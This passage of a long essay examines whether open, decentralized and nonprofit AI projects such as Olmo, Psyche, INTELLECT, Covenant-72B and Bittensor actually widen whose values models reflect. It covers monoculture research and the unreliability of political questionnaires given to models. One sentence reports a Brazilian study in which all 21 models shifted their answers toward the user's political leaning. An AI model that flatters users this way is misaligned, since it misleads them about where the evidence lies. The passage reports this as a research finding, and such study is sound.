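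A university department or a modest charity could therefore pay to adjust a small model late in training, while very few organisations could afford to rebuild the large one with different web text. Public money could help. In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, Biderman urged US senators to increase funding for open AI research, though the reasons she gave were American leadership in innovation and AI safety.

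The cheaper changes also depend least on full openness. Bhatia and colleagues, for example, shifted the stances of Meta's and Alibaba's models without needing the companies' training data. A group that wants a chatbot with a different outlook may do better to start from the most capable open-weight model. Full openness matters more to a group that wants to know where the model's original outlook came from, or that believes post-training can't make up for gaps in the base model's training data.

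Skill is another barrier. Biderman and colleagues had built Pythia themselves before they changed the pronouns in its training data, and the Johns Hopkins team studied Olmo without retraining it. Their work shows that experts can alter a fully open model and that outsiders can learn from one. It doesn't show whether a religious community, for example, could rebuild Olmo around its own outlook, or whether the result would be any good.

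### Seeing a choice and having a vote

People can know about a decision without having any say in it. In *Olmo 3: America's truly open reasoning models* (2025), a newsletter post on the release, Lambert disclosed that the preferred answers in Olmo 3 Think's preference data came from Qwen 3 32B, and the rejected ones from a much smaller Qwen model. Anyone can read this, object to it and use different data in their own copy, but publishing the choice gave nobody outside Ai2 a vote on it. EleutherAI's public channels gave outsiders a little more say, because they could object while a project was under way, although the people running it didn't have to listen.

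Defenders of openness can reply that the freedom to make another version is worth more than a vote. A minority that loses a vote still gets the majority's model, but it can make its own if the training recipe is published. This argument is strong for minorities that have money and engineers. Most chatbot users have neither, so they can choose only among the versions that others build.

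## Decentralized training and who decides what the model is taught

Because rebuilding a model is so expensive, supporters of the third view blame a few companies' control over computing power. They hope to train models on networks of scattered computers instead.

### The case for spreading training out

The fullest statement of this view is Nous Research's *Democratizing AI*, which introduces the company's Psyche network. Nous argues that only large corporations can afford the hardware for advanced models, and that this nearly guarantees systems that "adhere to a closed entity's vision for 'alignment'", meaning that company's idea of how a model should behave. If a network could use the large amount of idle hardware around the world to train a single model, more people could take part and no single organisation would control the result. When it announced Psyche, Nous objected to leaving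 superintelligence to "a few corporations and oligarchs" and said it wanted to bring together many widely varying models.

Engineers have largely shown that scattered computers can train one model. It is much less clear that this reduces anyone's control over what the model learns.

### Training over slow connections

Training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps. At each step, every processor calculates from its share of the text how the weights should change, and then the processors exchange and average their results. Special cables make this exchange quick inside a data centre, but over the internet it can take far longer than the calculation.

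Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, reduce how often the computers have to communicate. Each site gets a full copy of the model and trains it alone for a few hundred steps on its own share of the text. The sites then compare how far their copies have moved from the shared starting point and take the average:

*Δ = (1/k) × [(θ − θ<sub>1</sub>) + (θ − θ<sub>2</sub>) + … + (θ − θ<sub>k</sub>)]*

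Here *θ* stands for the parameters that all *k* sites started with, and *θ<sub>1</sub>* for the first site's parameters after it has trained alone. The average change, *Δ*, updates the shared model, and every site starts the next round from the updated model.

When eight sites trained a 150-million-parameter model together, communicating once every 500 steps worked slightly better than communicating at every step with the same amount of computation. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was 15.02 with infrequent communication and 15.30 with communication at every step. These experiments were small, and the largest model had 400 million parameters.

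For a model with 10 billion parameters, an update that uses 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter is 20 gigabytes and takes 1,600 seconds to send at 100 megabits per second. Using 8 bits per parameter halves that to 800 seconds, and sending an update only once every 100 steps reduces the average to 8 seconds a step.

INTELLECT-1, a real model of this size, exchanged 8-bit updates every 100 steps. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that INTELLECT-1 spent about 38 minutes computing each set of 100 steps and 8.3 minutes exchanging the results. With full updates at every step, its processors would have spent nearly all their time waiting.

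Another approach, described in *DeMo* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2024), makes each message smaller by borrowing an idea from JPEG image compression. Each computer keeps a running average of its recent updates and converts it into a form in which a few large components carry most of the information. It sends only those components and saves the rest, which can build up and be sent later. In tests on models with 300 million and 1 billion parameters, each processor sent up to 85 times less data than in ordinary training, and the models performed about as well.

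Nous, where Peng and Quesnelle work, developed this into a family of methods called DisTrO. The version in Psyche can send only the sign and position of each selected component. A computer can also start its next step while the previous results are still in transit. Nous claims that DisTrO reduces traffic by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, a much larger reduction than in the DeMo tests.

These methods are just as useful to big companies. Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to use several smaller clusters where one large cluster was hard to build. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes between decentralization inside an organisation, as with Meta's Llama 3, and decentralization by a community, as with INTELLECT-1. It argues that the community kind prevents monopoly. But if a large company can use the same methods to join up its own data centres,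 the spread of these methods won't necessarily narrow the gap between it and everyone else.

### How Psyche works

Psyche has a coordinator, a set of clients and a source of data. The clients are the computers that do the training. The coordinator is a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, in this case Solana. A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain together. The coordinator keeps the list of participants, moves training from one stage to the next and supplies the random numbers that determine which text each client works on.

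A training run proceeds in blocks of, for example, 500 steps. The coordinator waits until enough clients have connected. The clients then download the current model, train on their assigned text, and send each other compressed updates. Some also act as witnesses, confirming to the coordinator that the others are doing their share. At the end of each block, certain clients save a copy of the model. Clients can join or leave between blocks.

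Confirming that a client did its work honestly is harder. Two processors can get slightly different answers from the same text because they round numbers differently, so a checker can't insist on an exact match. Nous Research has more than one client do the same work and accepts results that fall within a normal range. If the range is too narrow, the network rejects honest clients, and if it is too wide, an attacker can gradually push the model in a chosen direction. At Psyche's launch, Nous described practical verification as "still an open problem", and the network began with suppliers that Nous had approved.

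Those suppliers may have been companies rather than hobbyists with spare graphics cards. Oracle, Lambda Labs, Crusoe and other commercial providers supplied the computing power for an earlier public test of DisTrO, on a model with 15 billion parameters.

Psyche's first big project was Consilience, a base model with 40 billion parameters. Nous planned to train it on 20 trillion tokens from two public collections of web text, FineWeb and FineWeb-2, and a collection of code. Nous chose these over datasets designed to raise test scores because it wanted a base model "representative of the entirety of the creative output of humanity". It also removed some less common languages from FineWeb-2. At BigScience, three fluent speakers could have added a language by taking responsibility for it. Nous describes no similar right for the people who supplied Psyche's processors.

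The run fell well short of the plan. The checkpoint that Lidin and colleagues tested had been trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, 6% of the intended total. It scored 24.2% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question, where random guessing would score about 25%.

In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, Nous Research said the run had proved that the network could train large models and that the company was moving from "provability to performance". It planned to test mixtures of educational web pages, mathematics and code for its next base models. PsycheFoundation, which publishes the network's models, then released a series of small models named after such mixtures. Nous also planned to use Psyche to train one of its Hermes assistants from a base model by ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

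Nous made these decisions, which were reasonable engineering but changed the network's purpose. People at Nous still picked the training text for the new runs, although Nous said the runs would have "no human intermediary". That phrase may fairly describe how a smart contract schedules the work.

### The INTELLECT models

In November 2024, Prime Intellect finished training INTELLECT-1, a base model with 10 billion parameters. Training used a trillion tokens and up to 14 sites, each with eight Nvidia H100 processors. The *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) lists 26 suppliers of computing power, including Hugging Face and the research firm SemiAnalysis, and many of the others appear only under online nicknames such as "kiteman". Participants needed Prime Intellect's approval, but it released the model with its checkpoints and training data. Anyone can therefore study or alter INTELLECT-1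 as they can Olmo, though this would also be true if it had been trained in a single data centre.

INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, followed in May 2025. Prime Intellect trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. Much of the computation goes into producing the attempts, which computers can do without constantly waiting for one another. According to *INTELLECT-2* (2025), this makes the method well suited to scattered hardware. The project was permissionless, meaning that people could contribute computing power without prior approval. A tool called TOPLOC checked the output of these unvetted computers.

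In reinforcement learning, what a model learns depends on the tasks it is given and on the programs that score its attempts. Someone who runs those attempts on a home computer affects how fast the model learns, but the person who writes the scoring program decides what counts as success.

For its next model, Prime Intellect went back to a single conventional cluster. *INTELLECT-3* describes a model with 106 billion parameters that started from GLM-4.5-Air, a base model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Prime Intellect trained it first on example answers and then by reinforcement learning, which took two months on up to 512 Nvidia H200 processors. The tasks covered mathematics, code, science, logic, research and software engineering, and none of these categories concerns how to handle a moral or political disagreement.

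The tasks came from Prime Intellect's Environments Hub, a public site where anyone can publish a task and the program that scores it. Writing tasks is a more promising way to influence a model than lending a processor to train it, since a religious charity could in principle write tasks that reward a fair account of its teachings. But Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3 on only a small fraction of the more than 500 tasks on the hub, so it still decided what the model was taught.

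### Who made the decisions

| Decision | Consilience on Psyche | INTELLECT models |
|---|---|---|
| Training text or tasks | Nous | Prime Intellect, with some tasks from a public hub |
| Starting model | Nous designed a new one | A new one for INTELLECT-1; Prime Intellect chose GLM-4.5-Air for INTELLECT-3 |
| Objective | Nous: a broad base model, not tuned for tests | Prime Intellect: for INTELLECT-3, better reasoning and use of tools |
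| Who could supply computing power | Suppliers that Nous approved | Approved suppliers (1), anyone with suitable hardware (2), a single cluster (3) |
| Release | Nous | Prime Intellect |
| Veto over these choices | Nous | Prime Intellect |
| Source | Nous Research; Lidin and colleagues | *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*; *INTELLECT-2*; Prime Intellect |

Neither company describes a vote or a formal veto for its suppliers, but suppliers can leave. Psyche pauses a run when too few clients remain, so if enough suppliers objected to the training text, they could stop the run by disconnecting together. They couldn't replace the text, and Nous could look for other suppliers.

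The way engineers judge these methods also counts against the idea that distributed training changes a model's values. They consider a method successful when it produces a model at least as good as one trained on a conventional cluster. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes training the same assistant twice, once on 24 Psyche nodes and once centrally. The Psyche version did better on a set of standard tasks, and Nous took this as confirmation that the network was ready for real products. The comparison was a good test of the network because Nous was trying to teach both versions the same thing.

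The DiLoCo experiments suggest a way to give groups that contribute computing power influence over what the model learns. Douillard and colleagues sorted their web text into groups of similar documents and gave each training site a different group. The final model predicted text about as well as when every site had a random mixture. A network could therefore let a library in Nairobi and a seminary in Kraków each train on its own collection without the model performing worse.

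This would give suppliers a real say in the data, but it might not give any of them a model they wanted. Averaging produces one set of parameters, so the library and the seminary would receive the same compromise model.

### Open participation in Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B is the largest model in this group, with 72 billion parameters and about 1.1 trillion tokens of training text. Covenant AI, the company behind the Templar training project, built it with computing power from participants who needed no approval to join. At least 70 contributed during the run. Lidin and colleagues call this fully democratized participation.

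Each participant, however, was expected to provide at least eight Nvidia B200 processors, data-centre hardware that few individuals own. An average of about 17 participants contributed to each update, and the limit was 20.

Because anyone could join, Covenant AI needed a way to catch people who sent in useless or copied work. Its system, Gauntlet, assigns every participant a portion of the text. A validator, a computer that scores the submissions, tests how much a participant's update improves the model's predictions on that portion and on other text. If the update helps more with the other text, the participant gets a negative score. The validator then selects the best submissions for the next version of the model. The network pays participants for useful work, so a low score reduces their pay.

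This is a sensible defence against cheating, but it also prevents participants from choosing what to teach the model. Someone who thought the model needed more Swahili newspapers, and trained on those instead of the assigned text, would probably look like a cheat. Psyche's method of repeating work is similarly restrictive, because two clients can be compared only if both were assigned the same text. A network that admits strangers has to control the data tightly unless it finds another way to tell honest disagreement from sabotage.

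Covenant AI prepared all the text in advance, nearly all of it web text from a public collection called DCLM. The company itself then turned the base model into a chatbot, outside the network, using example answers from public collections. The 70 or more participants had no part in this stage, though experiments by Bhatia and colleagues suggest that it is when a model's stances shift most. In Seger and colleagues' terms, Covenant-72B opened up the development of a model but not its governance.

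The technical result is still impressive. The computers spent 20 minutes calculating and then only 70 seconds exchanging updates, although the model was seven times the size of INTELLECT-1. The base model scored 67.1% on MMLU, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's Llama 2 70B, but it did worse on some tests of everyday reasoning, and Llama 2 came out in 2023.

The computation needed to train a model is commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. By that estimate, the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, needed about 77 times as much computation as Covenant-72B. Meta trained it on 16,000 H100 processors, whereas 20 participants with eight processors each have 160 in total, though of a newer and faster type. Llama 3 dates from 2024, so this comparison leaves out the large companies' newer models. Decentralized training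 is now a practical way to build a decent model, but large companies still have far more computing power.

### What token holders can vote on

Covenant-72B ran on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people in its own cryptocurrency, TAO, for AI-related work. Bittensor consists of many subnets, each with its own owner, task and token. Supporters of such networks often present tokens as shared ownership, which can suggest that holders vote on how the network operates.

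Bittensor's participants currently have no binding vote on the network's rules. "There is no on-chain voting today," according to *Governance*, the network's official guide as of mid-2026. Three keys belonging to the Opentensor Foundation control software upgrades and other rule changes, and their holders are known as the Triumvirate.

Bittensor used to have a Senate, whose members came from the network's leading delegates. Bittensor's *Governance* (2024) explains that a proposal took effect only after more than half the Senate approved it and a member of the Triumvirate then closed it. The network has since removed the Senate from its software.

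Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (August 2026) describes a replacement that is in development. A group of at most 20 selected people would submit proposals, and two of the three Triumvirate members would have to approve each one. A second group of at most 32 members could then cancel it with a 51% vote, with half of them representing the largest holdings and half the owners of subnets with the highest token prices. If they did nothing, the proposal would take effect automatically.

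Ordinary TAO holders would therefore still have no direct vote. The plan covers only the blockchain's rules and software, not the text that a subnet's model is trained on.

Taostats' *How it works* describes a free system for informal polls, in which holders can raise proposals and vote, with each vote weighted by the person's average holdings over 30 days. Holders of a subnet's token could use it to express a view about training data. But the results are only advisory, and because of the weighting, one rich investor can outvote a thousand small ones.

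Covenant AI left the Bittensor network in 2026 in a public dispute over who controls it. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* reports that Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, said Bittensor's promise that no single entity controls it "is a lie". He accused Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping authority over the network. BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* lists the complaints, including suspended payments to Covenant's subnets, the loss of its moderation rights and pressure through visible token sales.

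BTC-ECHO noted that nobody had independently confirmed these accusations, and Covenant AI had an obvious interest in the dispute. Bittensor's own guide confirms that a small group can change the network's rules without a vote, but that isn't evidence that Steeves abused his position. Bittensor says central control was useful while the network was getting started, but that a decentralized system must now replace it. After Covenant AI left, people close to Steeves announced plans to tie ownership of a subnet more closely to tokens that the owner has locked up. This might protect owners better, but it would give no new rights to the people who supply processors or use the models.

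### Joining Nvidia's coalition

Nous and Prime Intellect have also joined a more conventional project. In March 2026, Nvidia launched the Nemotron Coalition, a group of AI companies working together on an openly released model (NVIDIA, 2026). Nvidia makes most of the processors used in AI training, and the coalition's model trains on Nvidia's cloud service. Prime Intellect joined in June, and Nvidia listed Nous Research among the new members at the same time.

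In its announcement, Prime Intellect (2026) said that the hard part of building open models was no longer pretraining but turning a base model into something that reliably gets work done. It is contributing its hub, which by then had more than 2,500 environments from over 400 contributors, and the software for using them. Its focus had been shifting for some time. According to the list of announcements on its website, it released INTELLECT-2, its last globally distributed training run, in May 2025. Most of the later entries concern environments, agents and a hosted training platform.

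Joining the coalition doesn't mean either company has given up on decentralized training. It may give them more influence over a widely used model than a network of borrowed processors would, because they can help shape post-training. But Prime Intellect's priorities for Nemotron are software engineering, computer use, finance, data analysis and scientific research, and don't include a wider choice of moral or political viewpoints.

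### The builders' reply

Nous has always said that open participation in Psyche would come later. It planned to start with approved suppliers because the software was unfinished, then move to a permissionless network over time. That was reasonable, and INTELLECT-2 and Covenant-72B have since shown that such openness is possible by accepting computing power from people nobody had approved. However, those contributors could join without having any say over the training data.

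A better reply, borrowed from the case for openness, is that people who supply computing power don't need a vote on someone else's model if they can start their own. Nous Research imagines many groups of researchers testing different ideas at once, with its Psyche network providing more computing power to those that look promising. Such a network could produce a variety of models, including some that no large company would build. It would extend the freedom Ai2 offers, because a group with its own data and aims could also find the processors to train a model.

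Decentralized training makes more processors available to a community that wants a model in its own language or with its own religious outlook, but someone still has to decide that the model is worth training. The people who supply the hardware have to choose to join, and Nous points out that they can leave a run at short notice for better-paid work. Nous regards this as an advantage because it encourages people to lend hardware that would otherwise sit idle. The community would have to compete with that other work, by paying suppliers or by finding volunteers who own suitable machines.

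## The view that noncommercial developers reproduce the mainstream recipe

Sceptics expect that even a community with the processors it needs will choose much the same training text, model design and example answers as Google or Alibaba. They combine an argument from political economy, about who owns the things every developer needs, with one from computer science, about what happens when many systems share components.

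### What open AI still depends on

Widder, West and Whittaker (2023) argue in *Open (For Business)* that people apply the word "open" to AI loosely, often as marketing, and bring in ideas from open-source software that don't fit. A volunteer can change and rebuild a free text editor on a laptop, but rebuilding a language model from its code and data takes a data centre. Even the most open developers depend on large companies for computing power, software tools such as PyTorch (which Meta created) and much of their data. A later version in *Nature*, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, adds that vague claims about openness distract from how concentrated the industry is, and that powerful companies use those claims to influence policy. Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) similarly argue that some benefits of open-source software, including a wider spread of influence, don't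 fully carry over to AI.

Most of Widder and colleagues' argument concerns power. If Nvidia raises its prices, Ai2 has to pay more or train less, and that would be true even if Olmo and Qwen gave different answers to every moral question. Nvidia's processors and PyTorch work the same way whether a model is trained on sermons or on Reddit. To show that dependence leads to shared values, sceptics need the argument about data, because text contains opinions, and developers who rely on the same text may pass on the same ones.

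### Algorithmic monoculture

In a monoculture, many systems share components and so share errors, omissions and leanings. The word comes from farming, where a single disease can ruin a region that grows only one crop.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that a monoculture can do harm even when nothing goes wrong. In its model, two firms hire in random order, each choosing one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that is slightly more accurate. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second always gets the algorithm's second choice. If that firm had made its own ranking, it would get its own first choice unless the other firm had already hired that person. The benefit of an independent ranking can outweigh the algorithm's extra accuracy. Under fairly mild assumptions,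 each firm can do better by adopting the algorithm whatever its rival does, even though both would hire better people if neither used it.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, extend the idea to systems that share only some components. They predict that such systems will tend to fail the same people, and they measure this with a ratio:

*H = (share of people whom every system fails) / (share expected if the failures were independent)*

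An *H* of 1 means no more shared failure than chance would produce. In one experiment, separate models predicted whether people in US census data had a job, a low income or health insurance. Models trained on exactly the same people generally had a higher *H* than models trained on different samples of the same population. In a similar experiment with German loan records, the two sets of models had almost identical error rates, so a test of accuracy alone would not have shown the difference.

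An invented example shows what this could mean for opinions. Ten chatbots each have a 0.3 chance of a given slant, such as favouring nuclear power. If their developers work independently, the chance that all ten have it is 0.3<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.000006. Now suppose there is a 0.6 chance that all ten copy one source, which itself has a 0.3 chance of the slant, and that otherwise they are independent:

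*P(all ten) = 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.3<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.18*

It is now about 30,000 times as likely that all ten chatbots are slanted. The expected number of slanted chatbots is still three, so a researcher who looked only at the average would see no change. But people are less likely to have a choice, because the chance that the ten include both slanted and unslanted chatbots falls from 97% to 39%.

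### Pressures towards sameness

Real developers copy in several ways at once, and some kinds of copying are much more likely than others to affect values.

| Pressure | Example | Route to a model's values |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | Covenant AI used a public web collection, DCLM, for nearly all of its base model's text | Direct, because the pages contain opinions |
| Teacher models | Ai2 took preferred answers for Olmo 3 Think from Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B | Direct, because the answers may take sides |
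| Benchmarks (standard tests) | Ai2 aimed Olmo 3 at coding, reasoning and similar skills | Indirect, through the text that raises scores |
| Hardware | Ai2, Prime Intellect and Covenant AI all used Nvidia processors | None that is obvious |
| Funders | Stability AI and Hugging Face helped to fund EleutherAI | Indirect, through which projects get money |
| Staff | Many BigScience volunteers had jobs in industry | Indirect, through shared habits and ideas of a good answer |
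| User expectations | People compare open models with ChatGPT | Indirect, through pressure to match its abilities and style |

There is evidence that users push noncommercial developers both toward the mainstream recipe and away from it. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) studied discussions from 2023 to early 2025 on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own computers. Members cared about privacy, reliability and control. Some thought a model's weights far more useful than its training materials, since hardly anyone could afford to retrain it. They also complained that open models trailed commercial ones in general ability and in knowledge of other languages and cultures. A nonprofit that wants these users has to keep up on ordinary tasks, which leaves less money for anything unusual. But many members wanted "uncensored" models because they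 found the companies' safety filters paternalistic. Mainstream developers don't supply such models, though a chatbot that refuses less doesn't necessarily represent more viewpoints.

### How test scores can remove unusual text

Benchmarks can narrow a model's training text without anyone intending it. For example, a team might have a large pool of web pages that includes thousands of sermons. It might try two quality filters, train a small model on the output of each, and give both models the usual tests of science, general knowledge and common sense. If the model trained without most of the sermons scored one point higher, the team would keep that filter without having read the sermons. The tests don't cover what a Pentecostal congregation believes, so removing its writing wouldn't lower any score. Other teams would then adopt the filter because it had the best published results.

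*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes this kind of trial and error in the development of the DCLM filter. The developers needed examples of good writing to train the filter, so they tried various sources and checked each against benchmarks. They settled on both simple explanations from a Reddit forum and a public set of instructions and answers.

The researchers then made the hidden aim explicit by selecting text that resembled benchmark questions. They scored web pages by their similarity to the questions, trained a classifier to apply the scores to the whole collection, and by default kept the top 10% of the text. Models trained on this selection matched those trained with the best existing filters while using only 35% to 55% of the computing. That saving gives a nonprofit with a fixed budget a strong reason to select data this way. But models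 aimed at the standard tests were weaker at other tasks.

Small developers have the most to gain from strict filtering. At a small training budget, the best results came from keeping only 3% of the text, while the estimated best share for a budget a thousand times larger was 30%. A community with a small training budget therefore gives up more performance by keeping a wide range of text than a large developer would.

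Yet the pressure depends on which tests a developer chooses. When the researchers selected text to resemble 39 other benchmarks, models trained on it still matched or beat those trained with existing filters on the standard benchmarks. A religious or regional community could write its own tests and use them to select text, perhaps without the model losing much general ability. The study measured abilities, not opinions, so it doesn't show whether either kind of selection would change a model's answers to moral questions.

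### Do shared parts produce shared values?

Some of Bommasani and colleagues' own results count against the simple version of the monoculture argument. In one test, they built models to detect whether celebrities in photographs were wearing earrings or a necklace. They expected models adapted from the same base model to fail more alike than models trained from scratch, but the opposite happened. They suspect that the base model's much broader training data kept the adapted models from picking up quirks of the celebrity photographs.

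In their language experiments, they adapted one base model to several tasks, such as sorting news articles and detecting hate speech. The results were most alike when they left the base model fixed and trained only a small classifier on top of it. Changing 0.08% of the base model's parameters made the results about as varied as retraining all of them. Two models can therefore share nearly all their parameters without sharing their failures to the same degree. The experiments tested small classifiers rather than chatbots, but Bhatia and colleagues' work on stances also suggests that a modest amount of later training can matter a great deal. This also supports the sceptics' view, because developers who all take their example answers from a few commercial chatbots could produce models with similar opinions even if their base models differ.

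Models may also agree because they are both correct, just as good encyclopedias give the same boiling point for water. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) show how easily researchers can mistake this kind of agreement for copying. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly. If the models are independent and every question is equally hard, they should both be right or both be wrong on 68% of questions (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). But if half the questions are easy enough that both models always get them right, and each model independently gets 60% of the harder half right, the figure rises to 76% without any copying.

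Jo and colleagues applied a version of this correction to 72 language models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Once they accounted for each question's difficulty, most of the apparent monoculture disappeared, and some pairs of models even agreed slightly less than expected. However, the correction can hide real copying. It measures difficulty by how many models get a question wrong, so a question looks hard if every model has the same blind spot. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably have much in common, they found almost no excess agreement until they added other companies' models for comparison.

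These questions had correct answers, whereas questions about values often don't. Among questions about values, the nearest equivalent to an easy question is one on which nearly everyone agrees. Ten chatbots all condemning slavery is no evidence that their developers copied one another, but copying is a more plausible explanation if all ten take the same side on rent control. Researchers looking for a monoculture of values should therefore concentrate on questions that divide reasonable people.

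### How much harm would a monoculture do?

Raghavan, who helped start this debate, now thinks critics have exaggerated the danger. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), Hedden and Raghavan reject the common claim that a shared hiring algorithm shuts more people out of work. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people won't get one however many algorithms the firms use. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models.

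This defence works less well for viewpoints than for hiring, where another candidate gets the job when an algorithm rejects the first. When every chatbot leaves out a reasonable position, its supporters may lose without anyone else gaining.

Hedden and Raghavan also point out that a single system can draw on many sources. In their simulations, a shared algorithm that averaged every firm's estimate of each candidate chose better people than the firms did separately. A chatbot that set out all the reasonable answers would similarly reduce the need for many different chatbots. But averaging works in the hiring simulations because each candidate has a true value to estimate, whereas averaging a pacifist's view with a general's produces a third opinion that neither of them holds.

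They find the worry about exploration more convincing. They simulated a series of people choosing between two options of unknown quality, with each person picking whichever had done better so far. If everyone sees the same record, a run of bad luck can make them all abandon the better option. When people were split into groups that didn't share results, society more often ended up with enough evidence to identify the better option.

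The same could happen with training recipes. If one influential experiment finds that sermons lower test scores and every developer then removes them from its training data, nobody will find out whether they would help a larger model, or one with different aims. This gives nonprofits a reason to try unusual recipes even if their first attempts produce familiar opinions. Copying the mainstream recipe also has a larger downside than any one developer sees, because everyone loses the evidence that a different choice would have produced.

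### The questions that divide the four views

- **Do noncommercial models give different answers to contested questions?** Supporters of participation expect a difference when many kinds of people help to build a model. Sceptics expect little beyond what rewording a question would produce. Defenders of openness can accept either result, because they care more about what others can do with a model.
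- **How much training text do developers share, and would different text change a model's opinions?** If post-training overrides most of what a model picks up from its text, BigScience's careful choice of sources could do little for its model's values. Heavy sharing of text would then matter less to the sceptics' case as well.
- **How strongly do teacher models pass on their opinions, and how much new material does it take to reverse the effect?** Sceptics need the influence to be strong and hard to remove in practice. If a small set of new examples is enough, a community can start from almost any open-weight model.
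- **Do outsiders use published data and checkpoints to build models with a different outlook, and do people then use those models?** Openness widens the public's choice only if both happen.
- **Do groups that gain computing power choose different data and aims?** The case for decentralized training depends on this. Nous and Covenant AI, which had the freedom to choose, mostly used public collections of web text.
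- **Can a noncommercial developer afford to accept lower test scores in exchange for unusual text?** Sceptics think that funders and users will punish it for doing so. The other three views all need at least some developers to survive the attempt.

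## Do their models take different political positions?

Politics is a natural place to look for differences between noncommercial and commercial models, because people disagree about it openly and researchers already have ways to measure opinions. Those methods work less well on language models than on people. Changing one word of a question can greatly change a model's measured political position, and a model that understands few of the questions can score as a centrist.

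### Ways to measure a political position

The most common way to measure a model's political position is a forced-choice questionnaire. The Political Compass Test has 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", and four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The answers produce two scores between −10 and 10, one for economics (left to right) and one for social questions (libertarian to authoritarian). This makes it easy to put many models on one chart. But *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) points out that such tests have calibration biases, and that people don't normally ask a chatbot to pick from a fixed list of answers.

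Voters in several European countries use voting-advice questionnaires to find the party closest to their views. The questionnaires ask about concrete proposals, such as free childcare for at least three days a week. Researchers can group a model's answers by issue, so that support for both generous welfare and strict policing doesn't average out to the centre. However, each questionnaire reflects the disputes of one country at one election.

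Researchers can also let a model answer freely and have people, or another model, judge which side the answer takes. This is closer to ordinary use, but the judge's errors or leanings affect the result. Finally, they can ask members of the public to rate how slanted an answer seems. These ratings capture what readers notice, which matters if the concern is influence, but they depend on who the readers are, since a socialist and a conservative will put the centre in different places.

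All four methods usually reduce politics to one or two scales, so they may miss differences between models that those scales don't measure. For example, *Democratic or Authoritarian?* (Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) tests models on a scale from democratic to authoritarian.

### How the question changes the answer

A good psychological test is reliable (it gives similar results when repeated) and valid (it measures what it is supposed to measure). Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, add that a trait such as a political value may not mean the same thing for a model as for a person. They use such words only for systematic patterns in a model's answers. Those patterns still have to be stable.

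Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) reviewed 12 earlier studies in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* and found that ten had forced models to choose one of the Political Compass options. When they gave the test to ten models without forcing a choice, one open model and three of the four GPT models never picked an option. The model that picked one most often, from Mistral, did so 75.8% of the time. In a sample of 100 answers that the test would reject, 63% gave arguments for both sides and only 6% were refusals. This is a problem for anyone studying pluralism, because the test discards answers that give both sides, which an Overton-pluralistic model should produce.

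The researchers then increased the pressure, eventually telling the models that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-4 still hardly ever chose an option. The Llama 2 models obeyed a plain instruction to choose but stopped complying when the prompt included threats. A forced test may therefore compare models under conditions that affect each one differently.

Small changes in wording also changed the results. GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on economics and −1.9 on social questions when asked how it "perceives" each statement, but −3.2 and −4.4 when told to "state" its opinion. That gap is bigger than the one between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's website in 2020. Across ten wordings, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements.

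However, GPT-3.5 and the Mistral model put through the same exercise stayed in the libertarian-left quarter of the chart under every wording. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends using the test partly on the grounds that models' leanings point the same way across different questionnaires. The general direction of a model's answers is therefore more trustworthy than its exact position. If nonprofit and company models lean the same way, comparisons between them are unreliable, because rewording the questions can produce differences as large as those that remain.

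Newer studies test more languages and wordings. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* covers seven open models in 14 languages, with 11 versions of each statement, and reports significant variation between languages and between model families. The order of the answer options can also affect results, because models tend to favour options at certain points in the list. La Banca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization*, reports that all 21 models in a Brazilian study shifted their answers towards the user's political leaning. A researcher who reveals an opinion in the prompt may therefore mistake the model's agreement for its usual position.

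### Why weak models can look moderate

Imagine a five-point scale from −2 (firmly left) to 2 (firmly right). A model that picks answers at random will average about zero. Over 62 questions, its average will fall within 0.35 of zero about 95% of the time, so it will look like a committed moderate. A model that understands only some of the questions, and guesses on the rest, will look more moderate than it should:

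*measured average = q × true average + (1 − q) × 0*

Here *q* is the share of questions the model understands. If its true average is −1 and it understands 40% of the questions, it will score −0.4.

Noncommercial models are often smaller or older than the commercial models people compare them with, so guessing may affect their political scores more. The Consilience checkpoint did no better than guessing on a general-knowledge test. It might well score as a perfect centrist on a political test, and its supporters could mistake this for balance. The multilingual study found that larger models consistently gave more libertarian-left answers. Some of that may be a real effect of size, but guessing by weaker models could produce the same pattern.

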